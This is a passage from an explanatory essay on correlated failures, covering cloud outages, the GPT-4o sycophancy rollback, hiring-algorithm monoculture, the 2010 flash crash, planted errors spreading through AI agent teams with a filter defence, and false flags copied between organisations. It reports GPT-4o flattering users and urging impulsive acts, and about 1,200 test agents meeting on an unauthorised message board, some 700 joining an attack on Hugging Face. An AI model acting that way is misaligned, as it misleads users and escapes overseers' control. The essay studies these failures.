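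AWS ran several copies of the Enactor for resilience, but on the night of 19 October two of them interfered with each other and caused the failure. One was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, the second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with the old one. The second Enactor then began a routine clean-up, which deleted the old plan although it was now in use. After the deletion, DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led to any server, and no Enactor could repair the system.

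Customers and many of AWS's own services all looked up the same address, so this fault reached them without being sent out. It also affected people who had chosen data centres elsewhere. Redshift, another AWS database service, checked a common type of login through Northern Virginia, so customers using that login could not run queries in any region. Few customers could have known about that dependence in advance.

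The operators' timelines, counted from the first customer errors, compare as follows:

| | Cloudflare, 18 November | AWS, 19–20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Operator identifies the cause | 2 h 9 min | 50 min |
| Operator repairs the original fault | 3 h 2 min | 2 h 37 min |
| Operator considers the incident over | 5 h 38 min | 14 h 32 min |

Cloudflare spent most of the time before its main repair looking for the cause. AWS found the cause much sooner, but after the database came back, the failure spread from system to system. Systems that had relied on the database couldn't cope with the backlog, and some Redshift clusters stayed down until the following night.

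### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An outage is easier to detect than a decline in the quality of a language model's answers. During an outage at Cloudflare, an automated test caught the problem three minutes after the first errors. A language model that starts giving worse answers still returns a fluent reply to every request.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

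The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

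The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs ratings, which were also part of the model's training reward. A model that had become too agreeable would probably do well on such a test, and testing it on more users would only have made the good result look more certain.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

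An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure covers all of the service's users, and neither account estimates how many of them received sycophantic answers. The faulty version was fully in place only from Friday until the rollback, and not everyone who used it would have asked for the kind of advice that made it dangerous.

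### When competitors use the same algorithm

Something broke in all three cases, but monoculture can also make decisions worse when every component works as designed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of hiring.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and they choose in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. But if both firms use it, the second firm to choose gets the next name on the same list, and both firms underrate the same candidates, who would have another chance if one firm used its own recruiter.

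Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which two competing firms would both choose the same hiring algorithm, even though they would hire better people in total if both used recruiters. The first condition is that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second on that list. A separate ranking is therefore useful, so a firm will share its rival's algorithm only if the algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter. The second condition is that a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates for the other firm.

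Write U_A and U_H for the expected quality of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or a recruiter. For the second firm, write U_AH for the quality of its hire when the first firm used the algorithm and it used a recruiter, and likewise for the other combinations. Now make the algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it doesn't mind which method it uses itself:

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

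The left-hand side is also the total quality of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. By the second condition, U_AH is less than U_HH, so

U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_HH

If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but the total when both use it is still lower than when both use recruiters.

The loss may be small. In one of the paper's examples, with three candidates, it is about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire's quality falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases in which the loss turns a positive total into a negative one. But there is no loss under one standard model of ranking errors, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm improves the hires even if everyone uses it.

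*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models. On this evidence, the effect on particular applicants is a better reason to worry about monoculture than lower average quality.

### The same people rejected everywhere

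If every employer uses the same screening program, an applicant whom it misjudges is rejected by all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this *outcome homogenization* in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1 per cent of applicants would be wrongly refused by all three. If the actual figure is 2 per cent, that is 20 times the rate expected from independent errors. No lender could detect this from its own records, because its own error rate would still be 10 per cent.

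Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes different models fail the same people, using public datasets that included German credit records and US census surveys. They trained models for different tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. The effect was much clearer when measured across individuals than across racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

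Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on the same foundation model concentrated their errors less than classifiers trained from scratch, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

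These experiments used benchmarks, not real applicants, and employers rejected the same people long before they had software. But human prejudice varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant treated unfairly by one firm had some chance of fairer treatment at another. A shared screening program could remove that chance. By HireVue's own figures, 700 companies used its hiring tools in 2021, though clients may customise a supplier's tools or combine them with other information.

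### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying models from different companies, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

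Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared components. Two good students can fall for the same trick question without copying from each other. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer, perhaps because the question contained a trap or the official answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct than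 others.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with part of this objection by comparing each pair of models with a baseline that accounts for how often the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. It also uses a stricter measure of shared failure. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 40 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. Kim and colleagues' measure is 6 divided by 10, or 60 per cent, whereas the 2026 paper's is 6 divided by 40, or 15 per cent. The first measures how alike the errors are when both models fail, and the second also reflects how often they fail together. Neither figure is the ρ in the variance formula, so the 60 per cent can't simply be put into it.

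Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models, real résumés and real job descriptions. Each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers had used one model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were presumably unsuitable, but the gap between 0.3 and 20 per cent shows that choosing among many models does not make employers' decisions independent.

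By contrast, when 30 employers each had one job to fill and 60 people applied, 30 people ended up without work regardless of how the employers ranked them. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With one, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked at random. Among the markets that used language models, employers did best when they each picked one of the latest models, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random.

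The fact that someone can be rejected everywhere is a weaker objection to monoculture when places are scarce, because some applicants have to go without. It is a stronger objection for things like bank accounts or welfare benefits, where wrongly refusing one person doesn't free up a place for anyone else.

### Whether sharing can make failure rarer

The main argument for shared components is that they can be safer than the separate ones they replace, because their users can pool the cost of testing and a single repair reaches all of them. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that the language model BERT improved a wide range of systems at once.

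Suppose pooling makes the login system ten times as reliable as the separate systems, so it fails on 0.1 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent. The hundred services then have a tenth as many failures on average. If each failure does the same harm, sharing is clearly better. But suppose harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail at once, because people run out of alternatives. The independent services then do about 2 units of harm per day on average, while the shared system does 10. To break even, the shared system would have to fail only about once in 5,000 days, making it fifty times as reliable as each separate system. The square is an arbitrary choice, but whenever harm grows faster than the number of failures, a shared component has to be more reliable than the ones it replaces.

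The operators' accounts support the claim that a fault in a shared component can be repaired for everyone at once. Once Cloudflare had tested an old version of the file, it restored most of its services worldwide in six minutes. AWS switched off the faulty address automation in every region until engineers could fix it, which also protected regions where nothing had gone wrong. A hundred companies running their own systems would have had to find and fix such a fault separately, and some might never have heard about it.

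The claim about testing is less well supported. Cloudflare, AWS and OpenAI can all afford far more testing than a small firm, yet each missed a fault that affected many customers. Fixing one fault also leaves the others in place. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, 17 days after the first.

Tests of language models may have the same faults as the models they test. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that these graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. Shared faults can also help attackers. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a weakness to one kind of attack can carry over to many products built on the same model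 or on similar ones.

Using many suppliers also has limits, because suppliers that look separate may depend on the same things. If failures in each pair of a hundred services have a correlation of 0.1, the proportion that fail varies as much as it would for about nine independent services.

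## How automated systems pass errors to one another

Two systems with no supplier, model or code in common can still fail together if one uses the other's output. Suppose a shop's warehouse program misreads a delivery of 100 boxes as 1,000. Its ordering program accepts the figure and cancels the next order. The supplier's forecasting program then treats the cancellation as a fall in demand and cuts production. The ordering and forecasting programs both worked as designed, so testing either alone would not reveal a fault.

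### When failures multiply

The reproduction number n\* applies to failures much as it does to posts. It is roughly the number of systems that receive a faulty output, multiplied by the chance that each one acts on it and produces another. If five programs read a wrong price and each has a 30 per cent chance of acting on it and producing another error, n\* is 1.5, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of programs. A check that stops half of the wrong prices lowers n\* to 0.75, and the formula for reshares then gives an expected total of four failures.

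Adding links raises n\*, even if the links don't appear on any diagram. If ten systems accept the same password, a fault in any program that holds it can reach all ten, even if the program's job involves only one of them. Narrower permissions remove such links, and checks make the remaining ones less likely to carry an error.

An average n\* is a rougher guide for machines than for people, though. Copies of the same program respond to the same input the same way, so a wrong price that gets past one copy will usually get past them all. Programs are also often connected in loops, so a program can receive the effects of its own output as new information.

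### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A loop of this kind helped drive the flash crash. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

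Share prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Around 2:41 they began selling them, mostly to one another. The selling program's rule counted these trades as volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts they bought. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

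Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Indices that were already down more than 4 per cent from the previous day dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the E-mini began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling because firms had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved too far. Each firm protected itself this way, but together they left the market with very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which helped limit the losses.

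Malik and colleagues cite the same report but get the direction of the trade wrong. They write that the firm was buying futures and that its program "ended up paying more and more for the contracts". A firm that owns shares and fears a fall sells futures, because it can buy them back more cheaply after a fall and so offset its loss on the shares. Buying futures would have added to its risk. Malik and colleagues also say that soaring futures prices signalled a coming fall in shares, but a rising index future normally signals a rise. Regulators were already looking into selling in May 2010. FIA's *Special Report* (2010), from a futures industry trade association, mentions "a wave of selling" among the factors that the regulators presented to their advisory committee that month.

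Malik and colleagues are still mostly right about speed after the correction, since programs did carry a price move from one market to another faster than people could step in. But their claim that no human could break the circuit makes the system sound harder to stop than it was, because an automatic halt did break it.

The order of events is well established because exchanges keep time-stamped records of trades, but the cause is still disputed. Malik and colleagues list explanations that include typing errors, speculative bets, failures of market infrastructure, high-frequency trading and malicious traders. The selling program's role is open to some doubt because its rule limited it to about a tenth of recent trading. If a seller of that size could bring down the market, the thin supply of buyers and the reactions of other programs must have mattered a great deal. It is much harder to say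 whether another large order would have set off the same fall that afternoon.

### An error planted in teams of AI agents

Researchers can plant an error in a small team of AI agents and watch where it goes, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash without the selling program. These agents are language models that repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with software tools and observe the result. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of them. The researchers gave the first agent to act in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it.

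| Framework | How the agents are connected | Agents | Average share affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| CrewAI | Hub with workers | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Hub with workers | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | All read a shared conversation | 3 | 100% |
| Camel | All read a shared conversation | 3 | 100% |

The teams included reviewer agents, but these didn't reliably stop the error. In the LangChain team, the reviewer read only what the earlier agents had produced, so it had no independent source to check the notice against.

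The position of the error mattered more than the presence of a reviewer. The infection rate was 100 per cent when Xie and colleagues planted the error in the hub of a CrewAI or LangGraph team, but only 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph when they planted it in a worker. If those figures count agents, even the worker that received the error often failed to repeat it, because one agent in a team of four is 25 per cent.

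Their mathematical model explains why the connections matter. Let β be the chance, in each round, that an agent's output passes the error to an agent that reads it, and δ the chance that an affected agent drops it. The matrix A records which agents read which others, and the list s(t) gives each agent's chance of being affected in round t. While those chances are small,

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

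where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The long-run effect of the links depends on a single number, the spectral radius ρ(A). It is 4 if five agents all read one another, and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a hub. The error grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

An agent stays affected for 1/δ rounds on average and causes about βρ(A) new cases per round, so βρ(A)/δ is another form of the reproduction number. Adding links raises ρ(A), checking incoming messages lowers β, and correcting affected agents raises δ.

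Xie and colleagues fitted the model by running 20 trials of five agents for each structure, tracking a random codeword instead of a false claim. When all five agents read one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, which gives a ratio of about 59. The agents almost never dropped the codeword, but a meaningless string contains no error to correct, so this δ is weak evidence of how often they would notice a real mistake.

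The threshold also fails to account for spread in one-way chains. Nothing in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents in the chain. An error can pass down a chain without multiplying, and in a short chain that is enough to affect nearly every agent. Xie and colleagues call the ratio a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

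### A filter between the agents

One proposed fix is a filter that intercepts every message before the next agent reads it. The filter splits the message into single claims and compares each one with claims it has confirmed. It passes on those that follow from the confirmed claims and sends back those that contradict them, with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite. Uncertain claims either go through with a warning label or get a fuller check against a knowledge base, depending on the filter's mode. The fast mode skips the fuller check, the balanced mode uses it only for uncertain claims from influential agents such as hubs, and the strict mode uses it for all uncertain claims.

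Xie and colleagues tested the filter in three of the frameworks by inserting false claims as ordinary messages. A third of the tests stated the claim without disguise, and the rest presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The middle column below averages their published results for the disguised claims only.

| Defence | Runs that ended without the error | Disguised claims only | Average time per task |
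|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 6% | 101 seconds |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 86% | 150 seconds |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 90% | 179 seconds |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 215 seconds |

Self-review looks moderately useful in the overall figures only because bare claims usually failed anyway. The filter generally did far better, but in LangGraph its fast mode kept out only about 68 per cent of disguised claims, and just 20 per cent on one set of tasks. Its strict mode used more than four times as much text processing as self-review.

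In a separate comparison, the researchers switched off parts of the filter. When it could detect bad claims but not block them, only 3 per cent of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no defence. A defence must also allow the work to be finished. AGrail, an existing monitoring tool, kept the error out of roughly 75 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the tasks, but only 5 to 21 per cent of runs completed the task safely. With the strict filter, at least 88 per cent did.

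The filter used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split messages and check claims, and DeBERTa-v3-small, a much smaller language model, to compare them. In a test against human labels, about one in five of the claims that DeBERTa marked as supported were not. The system stores approved claims and uses them to judge later ones, so these mistakes can affect later checks. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, and a company facing an unfamiliar error may not have one. They don't name the model that ran the agents, so it is hard to judge whether a newer one would behave the same way.

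### Why ordinary errors may spread less

Xie and colleagues obtained the figure of 100 per cent by putting the notice in one of the best places for spreading an error, the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train language models to follow. An ordinary mistake is more likely to begin in one message among many, where another agent may ignore or contradict it. When the researchers inserted bare false claims as messages, the claims seldom reached the final result. The one large exception was MetaGPT on mathematical tasks, where 46.7 per cent did. The experiments also did not measure how often agents make such mistakes, and expected harm depends on that as much as on how readily the mistakes spread.

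Still, the setup is plausible. Companies do leave outdated instructions in their software, in the same privileged position as the planted notice. An error can also look authoritative without an attacker, as when an employee sincerely writes "as company policy requires" above a mistake. The experiments are good evidence that agents pass on errors that look authoritative, but much weaker evidence about errors in general. Because they used teams of only three or four agents, they also can't show whether a cascade would die out in a company that runs thousands.

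### The message board of July 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a much larger group of agents that became connected by accident. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

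That comes to nearly 60 messages or files per agent, and well over half of the agents took part. Part of this may have been a common-cause failure, in which agents with similar training and tasks arrived at the same behaviour independently instead of copying it from one another. Separating the two would require knowing what each agent had read before it joined. A board also lets one post reach every agent at once, so the spread may have looked more like a broadcast than a chain.

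The case shows that a plan of a system's intended links can badly understate n\*. The plan showed no links between these agents, so any formula based on it would have predicted no contagion.

### When agents share a model and also interact

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat contagion and common causes together. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but present the framework as preliminary and as their own view. They start from how banks estimate loan losses, multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and the share of it the bank would lose. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect.

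Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet of agents that share a foundation model. Because the agents' errors are correlated, part of the risk remains however large the fleet becomes. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.1, the variance formula for common-cause failures gives the proportion that fails a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points for 100 agents and still about 3.1 for a million. They prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

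In their framework, as in Xie and colleagues' work, contagion has a threshold. Splitting the fleet into separate groups can help contain an outbreak, but it does not remove the risk from the model the groups share.

Agents that defer to one another add a further problem. Take a simple linear version, in which an agent's chance of a harmful action is a base rate a plus a fraction d of the average chance among its peers. If every agent has the same chance x, then x = a + dx, so

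x = a / (1 − d)

With a base rate of 1 per cent, the chance doubles to 2 per cent when d is 0.5 and reaches 10 per cent when d is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee warn that deference may rise under stress, so that agents could start to act alike even without a shock that affects them all at once. They also note that closing the technical links between agents may not contain an outbreak if agents can still persuade one another. The July message board makes that possibility easier to take seriously.

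All the numerical parameters in the framework are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe setting them from real data as an open problem, so the framework can't be used to estimate how close any bank or market is to a threshold. Their policy conclusion is also stronger than their evidence. They argue that only prevention, in particular reducing dependence on any single model, can remove the risk of irreversible harm across the system, and that monitoring and later correction cannot. But their proof for a single agent assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is false where a person has to approve a payment before it leaves the bank. Separate models may also fail more often than a well-tested shared one.

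### What a catastrophe would require

Malik and colleagues argue that speed and interconnection make "global catastrophic event cascades possible", but it takes little evidence to show that something is possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine the claim more rigorously by breaking the path to disaster into steps: a hazardous process causes serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, the damage becomes civilisation-wide, and recovery fails as well. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the rest. They don't estimate how likely the whole path is.

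The flash crash began with a single large order and spread widely through trading programs that linked the futures market to the stock market. A trading halt then stopped it, and the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades because these existed only as entries in their records. A catastrophe would have to begin with, or soon lead to, harm that nobody can undo, such as damaged power equipment or missed medical treatment.

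It would also need links that keep n\* high from one sector to the next. Trading programs react to prices within milliseconds, but a power station does not shut down because its owner's shares have fallen. A failure can therefore multiply rapidly within finance but die out before spreading to other sectors. Shared cloud services and payment systems may provide some of the missing links, as the AWS outage suggests, but even then the cascade would have to keep going as fewer systems remained for it to affect.

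Finally, several barriers would have to fail in the same event, and the chance of that depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose five barriers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 events. But suppose the first still fails 10 per cent of the time, and its failure raises the chance for each of the others to 50 per cent, perhaps because they all rely on the same network. Then all five fail about once in 160 events. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of required failures is reassuring only if the failures have separate causes.

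None of the cases here comes near the final steps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself mean human extinction, since people live in many places and can adapt. The evidence supports concern about fast, expensive failures that spread between organisations, but it does not show that an ordinary software error could lead to the end of civilisation. Anyone making that claim still has to explain the later steps.

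The five-second halt was possible because one exchange ran the market for the contract and had the power to stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by the rules that bind them. A company that runs all the agents in a system can install a filter or switch the whole system off. When several companies' agents meet on a shared platform, each company controls only its own agents and depends on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, agents from unknown owners may interact with no central authority over them, so if their errors began to multiply, it isn't clear that anyone could stop them.

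## How a wrong decision about a person is copied between organisations

An error can also spread as a record about a person, and that record can stay in other organisations' files long after someone has fixed the system that made it. Suppose a shop's fraud program wrongly flags a customer because she placed three large orders in one night. The shop stores the flag with her name and email address and sends it to a fraud database that other companies consult. A phone company finds it there, refuses her a contract and adds the refusal to the database. Her bank then sees the flag and the recent refusal, both of which stem from the shop's error, and cuts her credit limit.

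After a program makes a single mistake about a person, organisations with quite different software can still reach the same result because they rely on the same record. This differs from one shared model rejecting an applicant everywhere, where the same program makes the same mistake many times.

### Why copies look like confirmation

The bank treats the flag and the refusal as two pieces of evidence. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a fraudster, and a fraud program flags 90 per cent of fraudsters and 1 per cent of honest customers. A flag is then 90 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest customer, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90:

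odds after k independent flags = (1 / 999) × 90ᵏ

After one flag, the chance that the customer is a fraudster is about 8 per cent. A second independent flag raises it to 89 per cent, and a third to 99.9 per cent. But if the second and third organisations copied the first flag, they would have done so whether or not she was honest, so the chance stays at 8 per cent. Someone who sees three entries without knowing where they came from could be almost certain that she is a fraudster when she is probably honest.

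A second review helps only as far as it adds new information. Suppose a reviewer who has already seen the flag agrees with it for 95 per cent of fraudsters and 50 per cent of honest customers. The reviewer's agreement then multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.9, which raises the chance of fraud from 8 to about 15 per cent. The file will still show that a person upheld the flag.

### Why the correction falls behind

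Flags spread easily because organisations build systems to send them. The shop's program uploads new flags every night, and the database passes them to anyone who asks. There is often no similar system for sending corrections. The shop may not know who has looked up the record, and the phone company may have copied it into its own files under its own customer number. The customer has to find out that the flag exists, work out who holds it, and persuade each organisation separately to correct it.

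Suppose twelve organisations hold the error and each receives the correction with probability 0.9. If these chances are independent, the probability that all twelve are corrected is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

If a correction has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of twelve organisations, independently of the others, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one keeps the error, and on average 1.2 of them do. For a 90 per cent chance of reaching all twelve, the chance of reaching each one would have to be about 99.1 per cent. If a single message instead reaches either all of them or none, the chance of a complete correction is 90 per cent, which is an argument for sending corrections through the same channel as the flags.

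One uncorrected copy can also undo corrections made elsewhere, because its holder may send the flag out again. An organisation that deleted the record in March may then receive it as a new report in June. To avoid treating it as new, the organisation has to remember that it once found the flag to be wrong, which is harder if it deleted the whole record.

### Credit files and background checks

Credit reporting has the best-documented cases, partly because its errors end up in court. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the United States Supreme Court considered an add-on to credit reports sold by TransUnion, a large credit bureau. The add-on warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American companies may not deal with. It compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to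 Sergio Ramirez because his credit report carried such a warning.

TransUnion v. Ramirez covered 8,185 people whose files contained a misleading warning. Over seven months, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them (about 23 per cent) to other businesses. The US Supreme Court held that only those people had suffered the kind of harm from the warning that let them sue in federal court. This is one of the few cases with a count of how many false warnings left the organisation that made them. The count doesn't show how many of the businesses turned someone away or kept a copy.

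Errors in credit files are common, though most are not dramatic. For a report to Congress in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help. About 26 per cent found at least one error that could affect their credit score. After disputes, 21 per cent of all participants had at least one report changed, 13 per cent saw their score change, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category. The figures are old, but they distinguish between errors that people claimed, errors that bureaus accepted, and errors large enough that they could affect a loan.

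*The problem with criminal records* (2024), by Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, compared private background checks on 101 people with their official state records. The checks that federal law regulates had at least one false entry for 60 per cent of participants and at least one omission for 90 per cent. The sample was small and every participant had a criminal record, so these rates do not apply to job applicants in general. Old data can produce such errors even if nobody types anything wrong. A company that bought court records in January will still list a charge that the court dismissed in March, until it buys or checks the records again.

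American law makes part of the correction automatic. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that investigates a dispute and finds that it supplied false information must tell every nationwide bureau that received it from the lender. But a bureau that deletes an item has to notify businesses that already received the report only if the consumer asks it to and names them, and only if they received the report within the past six months, or two years for employers. The consumer therefore has to work out where the false item went, although it reached those businesses without any action by the consumer.

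### Fingerprints of banned images

Online platforms share records about files as well as people. A *hash*, or digital fingerprint, is a code that a program computes from an image or video to recognise the same file later. In 2009, Microsoft released PhotoDNA, which can recognise an image even after small alterations. Platforms use it to find known images of child sexual abuse without staff looking at each one again.

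In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the main list of fingerprints and the CyberTipline, to which American platforms must report such material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Many of these came from the platforms, and Google alone had contributed more than 2.6 million by early 2025. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its own list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

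A wrong entry on such a list could block an innocent file on dozens of platforms. NCMEC's analysts look at each image or video at least three times before listing it, which should catch most mistakes by a tired or careless reviewer. Repeated review helps less when the image alone is misleading, because three people who see the same picture without knowing who took it or why may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

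The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes one such case. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper calls Mark, photographed his son's infection to keep track of it. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures for the doctor to review. Mark's phone backed the photos up to Google. They did not match the fingerprint of any known abuse image, but a classifier designed to find previously unseen ones flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos.

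Because of the flag, Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and pictures. He also lost his phone number, because Google supplied his phone plan. Without the number and email address, he couldn't receive security codes for his accounts with other companies, which had made no judgement about him. Google's report went through NCMEC to the police, who obtained warrants for everything in his account. NCMEC also counted his son among more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" for 2021, so a false alarm became part of a figure that people might cite to show how well the detection works.

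The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator couldn't reach Mark to tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. When they finally spoke, Mark asked him to tell Google, but the investigator said Mark would have to do that himself. Mark sent Google the police report, and Google still refused to restore the account. Its head of child safety operations said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had also found a problematic video from six months earlier, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it was probably a private family moment with his wife and son. A father in Houston went through much the same thing that week. The police cleared him, but he never got his account back either.

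In these cases, a flag passed from a platform to a public body and the police, but the finding of innocence did not travel back. The cases don't show a false fingerprint spreading between platforms. The New York Times explains that NCMEC adds new abuse images to the shared list, but doesn't report that either father's photos were added. Mark's wife deleted the pictures from her own phone because she feared they might have been.

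### The complaints against Meta

More recent complaints concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited comments on a case about a banned account and received more than 750 that met its terms. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Some had opened new accounts to get help and then lost those too, for breaking the rule against returning after a ban.

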